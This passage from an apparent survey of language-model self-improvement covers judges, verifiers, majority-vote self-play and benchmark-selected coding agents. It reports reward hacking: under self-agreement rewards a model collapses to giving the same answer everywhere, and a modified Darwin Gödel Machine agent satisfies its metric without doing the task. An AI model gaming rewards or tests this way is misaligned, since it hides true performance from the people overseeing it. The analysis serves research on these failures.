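(1 / (γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)].

The number κ₀ is the average, under the original model, of 1 divided by the probability of the favourite answer, so it is large for an unsure model. The number c is the lowest probability of any favourite answer in any round, and γ measures how far favourites lead the runners-up. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially as T grows, and in this sense the loop overcomes a poor start.

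This bound contains no term for correctness. Fu and colleagues define the "optimal" answer only as the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. They state that the early rounds create internal consistency and do not aim to fit an outside preference. The result explains why such a loop can stabilize instead of collapsing. It would imply better answers only if the model's most probable answers were usually right to begin with, a condition that also matters for majority-vote rewards.

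The bound also requires a large n when answers are long. If a model gives its most likely token a probability of 90% at each of 100 steps, the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Both κ₀ and 1/c are then at least about 38,000, and n must be larger still for the bound to be useful.

### Fixed judges and newer answers

A fixed judge avoids these problems but can become outdated. Singh, Xu and colleagues simulated this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) by training judges on answers from older, weaker models and testing them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Each test pair was a right and a wrong answer by the same model to a competition mathematics problem. The judge saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the right answer both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

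The table shows the judges trained with DPO, on problems that they had not seen in training.

| Judge | Untrained, older answers | Untrained, newer answers | Trained on older, tested on older | Trained on older, tested on newer | Trained on newer, tested on newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% | 27.8% | 39.4% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 33.8% | 29.1% | 56.4% | 54.9% | 59.2% |
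| Mistral-24B | 40.8% | 38.0% | 68.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% |

Every judge trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, whichever training method was used. But the untrained judges also lost 3 to 5 points, and they had no training data to become outdated, so much of the decline must come from the newer pairs being harder to judge. A stronger model's wrong answers may contain subtler mistakes.

The gain from retraining is better evidence that judges go out of date. Judges trained on newer answers were 4 to 7 points more accurate on newer answers than judges trained on older ones. They were about as accurate on older answers, except for the largest judge, which lost 2 points. Giving the outdated judges some further training on newer answers helped less, adding 3 points for the Llama judge and less than 1 for the other two, according to the published accuracies.

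The largest judge trained on newer answers also did worse on new questions, scoring 70% on them compared with 79% on fresh answers to questions from its training set. A developer who tested it only on familiar questions would overestimate its performance on new ones by nearly ten points. The effects of newer answers were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge.

None of the models in this study had been trained to score well with the judge. A successor trained that way could expose more of the judge's errors than an unrelated newer model would. But a fixed judge can stay reliable for a while even under such training, as Agnihotri and Kapoor's calibrated judge did. Over 100 steps of training against it, the model's answers grew longer, but the added length did not earn higher rewards.

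### Recalibrating a judge in use

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use "judge drift" only for the second kind, in which a fixed judge loses agreement with people because the cases change. They keep the judge's parameters fixed and repeatedly rewrite its prompt. Their judges, GPT-5.4-nano and a version of Gemma 4, rated chatbot conversations in online shopping for bias, toxicity and personalisation. They measured error as the average distance between the judge's ratings and human ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

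Kleinkop and colleagues tested six ways of revising each judge's prompt. Each run had 500 conversation turns, with revisions after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417 and an abrupt change in the distribution of human ratings after turn 214. Right after the change, all 12 combinations of judge and revision method lost some of their advantage over a judge that kept its original prompt. All 12 were ahead of it again by the end, though most had not fully recovered.

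One method, which rewrites only the scoring criteria, shows how adapting a judge can make it less accurate later. In one type of run with the GPT judge, the method's median error was 0.37 before the change, 58% lower than with the original prompt. Immediately afterwards it was 0.66, 12% higher than with the original prompt. These figures imply that the original prompt's error fell from roughly 0.9 to 0.6, so only the judge that had adapted to the earlier conversations became less accurate.

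Revising the criteria sooner reduced the error over the whole run from 0.53 on the fixed schedule to 0.47. The system revised them as soon as the average error over at least 20 turns reached 0.4, which required an immediate human rating for every turn. Kleinkop and colleagues concede that real feedback is sparse, late and often disputed. Human ratings are also an outside measure, so a selection loop that depended on them would not be an example of strong transfer.

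### Judges that learn alongside the model

*J-Zero* (2026) attempts to keep a judge up to date without human feedback. One model writes tasks, a second solves them, and a reward model judges the solutions, with all three training together. The solver kept improving when the judge kept training. In a comparison run with a frozen judge, progress stopped once the solver reached the judge's level, because the judge's scores no longer separated good answers from bad ones.

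Freezing a judge therefore prevents one kind of drift but can end progress early. The result does not rule out drift in the judge that kept training, because the curves in *J-Zero* end at each method's best checkpoint and leave out any later decline. The judge also started from an existing reward model, so the loop did not have to learn from scratch what a good answer is.

For agents that act in simulated environments, the environment can serve as the anchor. *S3Gym* (2026) compares the scores agents give their own actions with the rewards the environment gives. The agents' scores were only partly reliable, and less so when the reward depended on hidden rules, an opponent's strategy or the exact positions of several objects. Judging itself more accurately was not enough for an agent to improve, because it still had to turn the feedback into rules and strategies it could reuse.

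## Self-play scored by programs, proofs and majority votes

For some tasks, a program called a verifier can do part of what the rules do in Go. It checks an answer by a fixed procedure, such as running tests or checking a proof. Training the model does not change the verifier, and a persuasive style does not affect the verdict. But verifiers differ in how much they guarantee. Where no verifier exists, some training methods instead use agreement among the model's own answers.

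| Checker | What it certifies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement expresses what people meant, and why it matters |
| Code execution | A program's exact output for one input | Other inputs, and whether anyone wanted this program |
| Test suite | Correct results on the tested inputs | Every case without a test |
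| Agreement among a model's answers | The model often gives this answer | Whether the answer is right |

Of the three ways to score answers, a proof checker is the most like the rules of Go. In a language such as Lean, every step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a program checks each step. Running a program gives an equally exact result, but only for one input. A test suite compares several such results with the expected ones. Agreement among a model's answers is much weaker evidence that they are correct, because the model can make the same mistake every time.

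### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that sets and solves its own programming tasks, while a Python interpreter determines the correct answers. Each task consists of a program, an input, and the output the program returns for that input. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program from examples. In the last case, it sees half of the examples and a short description, and its program must also fit the hidden half.

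For tasks that ask for an output or an input, the loop works as follows:

1. The model reads a few earlier tasks and writes a new program with an input.
2. Python runs the program twice. A filter discards the task if the program fails, uses packages that could do harm or returns two different outputs.
3. The output completes the task, so the model does not need to know the answer to its own question.
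4. The same model attempts the task several times, and Python checks every attempt.
5. Training rewards the model for both jobs. A correct solution earns 1. The task itself earns 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeeded, or 0 if all of them succeeded or all failed.

The reward for tasks keeps their difficulty matched to the model's ability. In Go, this happens automatically because the opponent is equally strong. The reward formula favours the hardest tasks that the model can still sometimes solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A task that the model solves once in ten attempts gets a reward of 0.9, while one that it solves half the time gets 0.5.

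Zhao and colleagues started the loop with a single program that returns its input unchanged. The table shows average scores on human-written benchmarks before and after training.

| Model | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

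The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's overall average rose from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best earlier model in the comparison. That earlier model had trained on 57,000 selected problems.

Scores improved most in mathematics, although the self-play used only programs. Some of that gain may be ability the models already had but did not show. The 14-billion-parameter model started below the 7-billion one in mathematics, which is unusual for a larger model of the same family. The ordinary instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B scores 37.0 in mathematics. Absolute Zero brought the same base model to 38.4 without human-written problems, which is still a real gain.

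Like AlphaZero, the loop improves without matches between versions, because each attempt has a reliable outcome. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) counts such a loop as self-improvement, because its definition allows outside verifiers as long as the process is automatic. The loop is not strong transfer, though, because the interpreter supplies an outside measure at every step.

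The interpreter also checks only the answer. Llama 3.1 occasionally wrote reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found concerning, but a correct answer would still have earned the full reward.

### R-Zero

Python can compute the answer to a programming task but not to most questions in words. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, therefore replace the interpreter with a vote. Two copies of a model, a questioner and a solver, train in turn:

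1. The questioner learns to write mathematics questions on which the solver is unsure. The solver answers each question ten times, and p is the share of its answers that match the most common one. The questioner earns 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for repeating itself.
2. The questioner writes 8,000 questions, and the most common of the solver's ten answers to each becomes its label.
3. A filter keeps the questions on which three to seven of the ten answers agree.
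4. The solver trains on these questions and earns 1 for every answer that matches the label.

When a majority vote supplies the labels, harder questions tend to get less accurate ones. The questioner gets the highest reward when only half of the answers agree, and a vote that close is often wrong. In Absolute Zero, labels for hard tasks are as accurate as labels for easy ones.

Collecting more votes helps only if the right answer is already the solver's most likely one. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the solver is right 60% of the time. The majority vote among 11 answers is then right 75% of the time, and among 101 answers 98% of the time. If the solver is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 25% and 2%.

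Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which initially averaged 42.6% on seven mathematics benchmarks. They checked the labels against answers from Google's Gemini. The last two columns show a variant in which one model plays both roles.

| Round | Benchmark average | Correct labels | Benchmark average, one model | Correct labels, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1% | 71.0% | 47.3% | 63.4% |
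| 2 | 48.4% | 56.2% | 47.0% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 48.8% | 45.6% | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5% | 42.2% | 43.9% | 33.8% |

With two models, the benchmark average rose for three rounds while the labels became less accurate each round. Harder questions explain part of the decline in accuracy. The solver from round 1 correctly answered 59% of the round 1 questions but 47% of those from round 3. The labels' exact accuracy is uncertain because the reference answers also came from a model. When Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o's answers as the reference and a smaller sample, the labels were right 79%, 69% and 63% of the time in the first three rounds.

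Labels that are wrong half the time can still help, because a majority vote is usually more reliable than a single answer. On the round 1 questions checked with GPT-4o, the labels were 79% accurate, compared with 48% for the original model's single answers. Wrong labels may also do less damage than you would expect from their number if the errors differ from question to question, because they then do not all push the model in the same direction.

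Label errors do not fully explain the later decline either. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to get worse when 71% of its labels were still correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until fewer than half of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that models also lose variety when they train only on their own output.

The one-model variant peaked after the first round. Absolute Zero also uses one model as questioner and solver, but its interpreter catches mistakes that the model makes in both roles.

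An exact checker is not always better in the short run. When Huang and colleagues ran Absolute Zero on the same 4-billion-parameter model, it averaged 46.4% in mathematics, about 3 points below R-Zero. Absolute Zero trained the model on programs, while R-Zero trained it on mathematics, so training on the tested skill with a noisy checker seems to have helped more than training on a related skill with an exact one.

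### When a model learns to agree with itself

R-Zero's decline could come from bad questions as well as bad labels. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) largely avoided bad questions by using existing mathematics problems and withholding the answers. At each training step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems and received a reward of 1 for every answer that matched the most common answer to that problem.

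At first, training on majority votes worked about as well as training on the true answers. On two of the three training sets, with 12,000 and 919 problems, the two methods reached about the same best accuracy. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, training on votes reached 75% of the final accuracy from training on true answers. In all three cases, accuracy on separate competition problems roughly doubled.

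On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward suddenly jumped. The model had started to write essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. The same happened after more than two passes through the set of 12,000 problems.

The reward makes this outcome attractive. Let π(a|x) be the probability that the model gives answer a to question x. With many votes, the average reward on that question is close to

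max over a of π(a|x),

while accuracy is π(a*|x), where a* is the right answer. A model that gives its favourite answer to each question 60% of the time earns about 0.6. A model that answers "7" to everything earns 1. A gate that promoted whichever version agreed with itself more would therefore choose the collapsed one.

The theorem by Fu and colleagues in the previous section describes a loop that makes a model more certain of the answer it already gives most often to each question. Shafayat and colleagues' model instead learned to give the same answer to every question, probably because that was easier than learning thousands of different ones. When they trained it on only 30 competition problems, accuracy did not collapse. The model settled on one answer per problem, after which the votes provided little further training signal.

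Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Early stopping needs true answers to a few problems. With 1% of DAPO set aside for this purpose, about 174 problems, they could stop training near its peak.
- Labels from the original model's votes, collected once before training, made training much more stable and gave similar accuracy.
- Training on the third of DAPO where the original model's answers agreed most often prevented the collapse for three passes. Accuracy came close to that of training on the whole set with true answers.

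Early stopping can support only weak transfer. The result with fixed labels is more surprising, because freezing the labels did little harm here, whereas progress in *J-Zero* stopped once the solver had caught up with a frozen judge. The updated votes had apparently added few correct labels missing from the original votes. Choosing easy problems also doesn't require true answers, but a model that practises only on problems it mostly solves will eventually run out of things to learn.

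### Longer runs in 2026

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds on the same 4-billion-parameter model. The benchmark average rose from 46.2% to 49.1% in round 3, then fell to 34.6% by round 10.

The questions got worse along with the labels. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged 76.5% of them valid in round 1 but only 39.5% in round 5. The rest had missing conditions, contradictions or ambiguous definitions. A vote still produces a label for such a question, even though it has no right answer. Only 28% of the questions that passed the filter in round 5 were valid, although Huang and colleagues had expected it to remove bad questions. The filter is designed to keep questions on which the answers disagree, and a question without a right answer tends to produce scattered answers.

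To test whether invalid questions matter, Li and colleagues trained the model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. One version included 507 invalid questions, and in the other GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired them. The final benchmark average was 46.5% with the invalid questions and 49.9% with the repaired ones. Training on the version with invalid questions barely improved the model's average.

The questions also became repetitive. By round 5, three types made up about 60% of a sample of the training questions. R-Zero penalizes repetition by comparing wording, so the questioner could avoid much of the penalty by rephrasing the same problem.

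Li and colleagues' method, R-Quest, first teaches the solver to reject invalid questions. During the loop, the questioner loses reward if most of the solver's attempts reject its question. It earns nothing if a frozen copy of the original model judges that any of eight other questions from the same batch poses the same type of problem. The labels still come from a majority vote.

| After ten rounds | R-Zero | R-Quest |
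|---|---|---|
| Valid questions | 49.0% | at least 94.5% |
| Correct labels on valid questions | 2.1% | 54.7% |
| Benchmark average | 34.6% | 51.9% |

R-Zero's 2.1% corresponds to two correct labels on 97 questions. R-Quest stayed above R-Zero's best score in every round, which is good evidence that a loop without an exact checker can remain stable for much longer than three rounds. R-Quest also improved the model's programming and general reasoning, but the last five of its ten rounds added little, raising its best average from 51.6% to 51.9%.

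R-Quest also needs outside help. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the examples that taught the solver to reject invalid questions, and every later round of training reused some of them. Initial training on these examples raised the benchmark average by only 0.9 points, so most of the gain came from the self-play loop. But without feedback on validity, the model's performance collapsed in the later rounds.

Breaking up a problem can also keep labels accurate for longer. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) builds the label for a larger problem from answers to smaller parts. In a task of finding a path through a grid, 99.1% of these labels were correct in round 1 and 93.8% in round 12, while every label the model produced directly was wrong. On tasks in Bash, a command language, label accuracy fell from 90.6% to 80.6% in three rounds. The method depends on how well the answers to the parts combine.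 In one variant, the accuracy of labels for addition fell from 38.0% to 3.2%, because longer numbers have more carries from one block of digits to the next.

### Selecting agents by benchmark

Programs can also select which version of a system to keep. The strictest proposal is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, described in *Goedel Machines*, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code but makes a change only after proving that the change is useful. Such a proof is practically impossible for a real coding agent, since a new tool may help with some models and tasks and hinder with others.

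Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, accept test results in place of a proof. Their agent consists of a fixed language model and the Python code around it, which contains its prompts, tools and way of working. The model's parameters never change. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats these steps 80 times:

1. A program picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent can be picked.
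2. The parent reads records of its own test attempts, proposes a change and edits a copy of its code.
3. The new agent tries 10 programming tasks, and promising agents go on to larger sets. On SWE-bench, where agents make changes to existing software projects, the largest set has 200 tasks.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

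The table compares the first agent with the best one that the system found. Polyglot is a set of tasks in several programming languages.

| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, used for selection | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with a different model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used for selection | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
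| Polyglot, best agent from SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, best agent from Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

On Polyglot, the gain was 24 points on the tasks used for selection but 16.5 on the full benchmark, which is consistent with the winner's curse. The best evidence of a general improvement is that the agent selected only on SWE-bench doubled the first agent's score on Polyglot. The agent selected on Polyglot gained much less on SWE-bench.

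Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without an archive, so that each agent could modify only the latest working version. It did worse, because one bad change made all later ones harder. But each new version replaced the old one even if it scored lower, so the comparison doesn't show whether an archive is better than a gate that promotes only winners. An archive may be better, because the best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored below their parents, and a strict gate would have rejected both. However, some apparent declines may be noise, since an agent that truly solves 40% of tasks has a standard error of about 6 points on 60 tasks.

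A test suite can also fail to measure what its designers wanted. Zhang and colleagues report that, in a separate experiment, one modified agent satisfied the metric without doing the task the metric was supposed to measure.

The design assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving its own code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found a mismatch between the two in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, so an agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. Suppose one agent solves 40% of tasks and its descendants average 38%, while another solves 35% and its descendants average 50%. A gate would keep the first agent, even though the second is the better one to build on.

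Wang and colleagues instead score an agent by its clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. The system uses Thompson sampling to choose which agent to modify next, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). It draws a random success rate for each clade from the range that the results so far make plausible, and picks the highest. A clade with few results has a wide range, so it can still be picked.

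Later systems change other parts of the process. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) bases each change on controlled comparisons between agents, whereas earlier systems used one agent's record on one task. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer agent evolves together with the coding agent and gives extra feedback before the full test. The reviewer is again a judge that changes over time, but the full test remains as a check on it.

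### Machine-checked mathematics

On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a version confirmed by the proof checker Lean followed the next day. OpenAI published both versions in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The result also implies, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians did not settle the three-dimensional case until 2025.

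A second example concerns the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. In November, OpenAI proved that the minimum number of operations needed to transform n numbers in the standard linear-circuit model is about n√(log n). Andreas Maier reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (December 2026) that this result also has a Lean proof.

Unlike R-Zero's labels, which became less reliable as its questions got harder, Lean's checks are as reliable for a new theorem as for a textbook exercise, because the program applies the same rules to both. Lean can check a proof that neither it nor any mathematician could have found, an extreme case of the generation-verification gap discussed in the next section. Selection with such a checker can therefore continue past the level of human experts, as it did in Go. But the checker doesn't come up with the proofs, so the model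 still has to produce some correct ones before selection can work.

People also have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. If someone translates a definition wrongly, Lean may correctly certify a different or weaker theorem. Reading the statement for such errors is much less work than checking the whole proof, but a program that checks only the proof cannot do it.

A correct statement and proof may not be what mathematicians want most. On September 11, 2026, 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks. They consider solving a problem only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

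Their objection is that winning is the goal itself in Go but not here. A proof that nobody can follow passes the same Lean check as one that explains why the theorem is true and suggests how to prove others. If a developer promoted whichever model proved more theorems in Lean, the models' explanations could get worse even if every proof was correct. This matters little to someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true. But Lean cannot measure how much a reader learns from a proof, so selecting models for that would again require a judge.

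## Whether selection can take a model past its judge

Lean can check proofs that it could never find, but on most tasks the judge is a person or a model that makes mistakes. Whether such a judge can promote models beyond its own level depends on what "level" means.

### Three meanings of a judge's level

The word can refer to any of three abilities:

- Solving is how often the judge gets a task right when it does the task itself.
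- Marking is how often it can tell a right answer from a wrong one. When exactly one of two answers is right, this is the probability q from the win-rate formula.
- Ranking is how often it identifies the better of two versions after comparing them on many tasks.

Someone who cannot sing may be right six times out of ten about which of two singers hit a wrong note, and after a few thousand songs may know which singer makes fewer mistakes. Similarly, in experiments by Stephan and colleagues, judge models that were mediocre at marking still ranked models almost perfectly.

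Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, compared solving with marking for 11 judge models on 21 tasks. Each judge answered a question itself and also decided whether a weaker model's answer was right. Judges that solved more questions tended to mark better, and each judge got much higher marking scores on questions it could solve. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, Llama 3.1 405B scored 89% on the questions it could answer and 33% on the rest. (The score is F1, which is high only if most of the answers a judge accepts are right and it accepts most of the right ones.)

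Much of this difference, though, came from how many of the answers were right. The judges were lenient, and on MMLU-Pro the share of answers they marked right was 11 to 22 percentage points too high. A lenient judge is more accurate when most answers are right, and weaker models probably also fail on the questions a judge can't solve. Question by question, Lin and colleagues found only a weak correlation between whether a judge could solve a question and whether it marked answers to it correctly.

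The correlation rose by 0.35 on average when the judge used its own answer as a reference. This method made Zhou's judge much harder to fool, but it also makes marking depend on the judge's ability to solve the problem. If the judge gets a problem wrong and trusts its own answer, it will reject a challenger's correct answer.

### What many comparisons can do

The argument that selection can take a model past its judge has three premises. First, checking an answer can be easier than producing one, so a judge that solves few tasks may still have a q above ½. Second, any q above ½ gives the more accurate version an expected win rate above 50%. Third, enough comparisons will reveal even a small lead. If all three hold, a judge can choose correctly between two models that both solve far more tasks than it does, and can do so again for the next challenger.

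By the win-rate formula, a judge with q = 0.6 needs 10,000 comparisons to detect a 10-point improvement, 40,000 for a 5-point improvement, and a million for a 1-point improvement. Nothing in this calculation prevents selection from taking a model past the judge's own solving ability.

The table shows how often the better version wins most of the verdicts when it is 10 points more accurate.

| Comparisons | q = 0.6 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.4 |
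|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58% | 50% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 50% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | under 0.1% |

When q is below ½, the better version wins only by luck. More comparisons make that less likely, so the developer becomes more confident in the wrong choice.

An average q above ½ is not enough either. The formula assumes that the judge is equally accurate whichever version is right. Suppose only the challenger is right on 15% of prompts and only the incumbent on 5%, so the challenger is 10 points better. The judge picks the right answer 45% of the time in the first group and 80% in the second, which averages to 54% across the two groups. The challenger still loses, with a win rate of 0.15 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or about 48%.

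The argument therefore needs the further premise that the judge's errors are uncorrelated with the differences between the versions. This premise is most doubtful when a challenger is about to overtake the judge, because many of the tasks that only the challenger gets right will then be tasks the judge cannot do.

### Judging answers that the judge could not fix

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether judges do worse on such tasks. They took a strong model's answers to 500 hard prompts and had another model plant errors in them, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. They then had a model revise each damaged answer twice, once with simulated user feedback about the error and once without.

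The most useful pairs are those in which only the revision with feedback fixed the error, because the judge should then prefer that revision. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred it in 81% of 574 such pairs written by Qwen3-8B, a small model, but in only 55% of 205 pairs written by the stronger Gemini 3 Flash. Errors that a strong model had missed on its own were evidently also harder for the judge to see.

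In a repeat of the comparison with 1,000 pieces of real user feedback, the judge preferred the corrected answer in 54% of the small model's pairs and 34% of the stronger model's. The judge could also declare a tie, and these figures count ties as failures, so the 34% doesn't establish that q is below ½. If ties count as half a win, as in the formula, q for the stronger model could be anywhere from 34% to 67%. It is also uncertain which answers were really corrected, because a model decided this and its agreement with human checks had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

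A more direct test used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge of Qwen3-8B's revisions. Gemini 3 Flash preferred the corrected answer 87.7% of the time on prompts where it had fixed the planted error without help, and 72.2% of the time on prompts where it had needed feedback. Failures to solve are therefore correlated with failures to judge, although this may be because subtle errors are harder for any judge.

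This result gives some support to both sides of the argument. Even on errors it had failed to fix, the judge was right far more often than wrong, so it was better at marking than at solving. But its accuracy fell by 15.5 points on the prompts where a better challenger would differ from it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B judge its own revisions, and it struggled to prefer the corrected ones.

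### The generation-verification gap

The first premise, that checking can be easier than producing, has a standard measure. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as the improvement in a model's average quality when a verifier filters or reweights its answers:

gap = quality after filtering − quality before filtering.

(Their verifier is a language model that scores answers, so it is a judge in the terms used here.)

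As in Zhou's bound, let a be the model's accuracy, m the share of right answers that the judge rejects and f the share of wrong ones that it accepts. Among the accepted answers, the share that are right is

a(1 − m) / (a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f).

The share of accepted answers that are right exceeds the model's own accuracy, a, whenever the judge accepts right answers more readily than wrong ones. The formula for this share does not include the judge's own accuracy at solving the problems. If the model is right 30% of the time, and the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, 46% of the accepted answers are right, which is 16 points above the model's accuracy.

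Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from models of the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. With nearly every scoring method, the smallest models had no positive gap on mathematics problems, even though they solved some of them. Larger models did better, and with a stable scoring method, the gap as a share of the possible improvement rose steadily with the computation used in pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text.

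The researchers also paired each model with judges of other sizes. The gap grew with a stronger judge and shrank with a stronger generator, whose mistakes are harder to detect. A smaller model judging a larger one sometimes produced no gain. These results are a problem for the argument from many comparisons because they suggest that a fixed judge's q falls as the models it selects improve.

Whether checking is easier than solving also depends on who does the checking. A program can check a completed Sudoku much more easily than it can solve one. On 4-by-4 Sudokus, filtering raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen-2 model (72 billion parameters) from 9% to 26%, but the three smaller models gained nothing. They had few correct solutions to choose from, and Song and colleagues suspect that they also lacked the reasoning needed to check one.

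Trivia questions showed almost no gap at any model size. On Natural Questions, the same models answered up to 41% of questions correctly, but filtering added less than 1 point. If a model does not know who won a prize, reading a wrong name may not help it notice the mistake.

### Facts that a model recognises but cannot recall

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found a clear gap for facts when they controlled what the models had learned. They distinguish this gap from the computational gap, as in Sudoku, and the aesthetic gap, where a model prefers a stronger model's writing to its own but cannot match it. An aesthetic gap would matter most for essays but is also the hardest to measure objectively.

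The researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight models on sentences stating them. They tested whether each model could recall a fact and whether it could tell the true version from a false one. Every model learned to recognise the facts before it could recall them. After further training on unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly.

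With enough training, the gap between recognising and recalling facts usually closed again because the models could do both. This helps explain the result on Natural Questions. The gap appears only for facts a model has seen a moderate amount, because it can neither recall nor recognise facts it has hardly seen and can do both for facts it has seen often. Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024.

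The two studies also measure different things. Davidson's models judged true and false statements written by somebody else, whereas Song's judged their own answers. Being able to recognise the right name cannot help a model that never produces it. This ability would be more useful in a judge comparing two different models, one of which may produce the name.

A judge can also fail on facts that have changed. When the researchers changed a fact and continued training, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. On such questions, a judge like this cannot tell an up-to-date challenger from an outdated incumbent, so its q is about ½ and more comparisons do not help.

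### Sharpening

A model that judges its own answers during training gets no outside information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain that it can still improve through what they call sharpening, where it concentrates its probability on the answers it already rates highest.

In their theory the rating is the log-probability of the whole answer, the same reward that Fu and colleagues used in their later guarantee. Calculating this for a given answer is easy, but finding the answer with the highest probability can be extremely hard. Suppose a model begins its answer with "A" 60% of the time and then chooses evenly among ten continuations, so each of these answers has a probability of 6%. The other 40% of the time it begins with "B" and always continues the same way, so that answer has a probability of 40%. If the model picks the most probable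 token at each step, it starts with "A" and produces one of the 6% answers. Sampling several answers and comparing their probabilities would show that the "B" answer is more probable.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on seven models and six tasks by sampling 50 answers and keeping the most probable. This was often more accurate than choosing the most probable token at each step. The method works when a model's most probable complete answer tends to be right, but nothing in the process checks whether it is.

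The number of samples needed to sharpen a model depends on how often the original model produces its best answer. For methods that only sample from the original model and look up the probabilities, Huang and colleagues prove that this number grows in the worst case at least in proportion to κ₀, ignoring logarithmic factors. κ₀ is the number in Fu and colleagues' bound that is large for an unsure model. A model that gives its best answer once in a thousand attempts therefore needs many more samples than one that gives it every third time. Reinforcement learning that explores new answers can sometimes avoid needing so many samples, but it still moves the model towards the answer that the original model rates highest.

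### Does a changing judge lift the ceiling?

With a fixed judge, each round of filtering in the previous example multiplies the odds of a right answer by (1 − m)/f, which is 2. If training reproduces the filtered answers exactly, accuracy rises from 30% to 46%, 63%, 77% and 87% over four rounds. If the judge's error rates were the same on every question, accuracy would approach 100% with more rounds, however poor the judge was at solving the questions itself.

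In practice, a judge's error rates vary from question to question. If it accepts one wrong answer more readily than the right one, every round makes that wrong answer more common. After many rounds, the model answers each question with whichever of its possible answers the judge accepts most readily. If that answer is right for 80% of questions, accuracy approaches 80%, even if the judge itself can solve only half. A model can thus learn to solve more questions than the fixed judge that selects its answers, but the judge's marking still limits the model's accuracy.

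Updating the judge each round can change the limit. With log-probability as the reward, an exact update never changes the ranking of the answers, so updating the judge makes no difference. But a judge that reads answers and writes verdicts may reach different verdicts after training. It could learn to recognise an error it used to miss, or to accept one it used to catch, and the loop has no independent check to distinguish the two.

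The limit on self-training also depends on the kind of task. Huang and colleagues point out that self-training cannot create information the model does not have, so a model that lacks an obscure date of birth cannot learn it this way. But the statement of a mathematics problem already determines the answer, and the model may lack only the computation needed to find it. A model that uses its first improvements to solve and check harder problems could in principle keep improving, so the limit for the first round need not hold for later ones.

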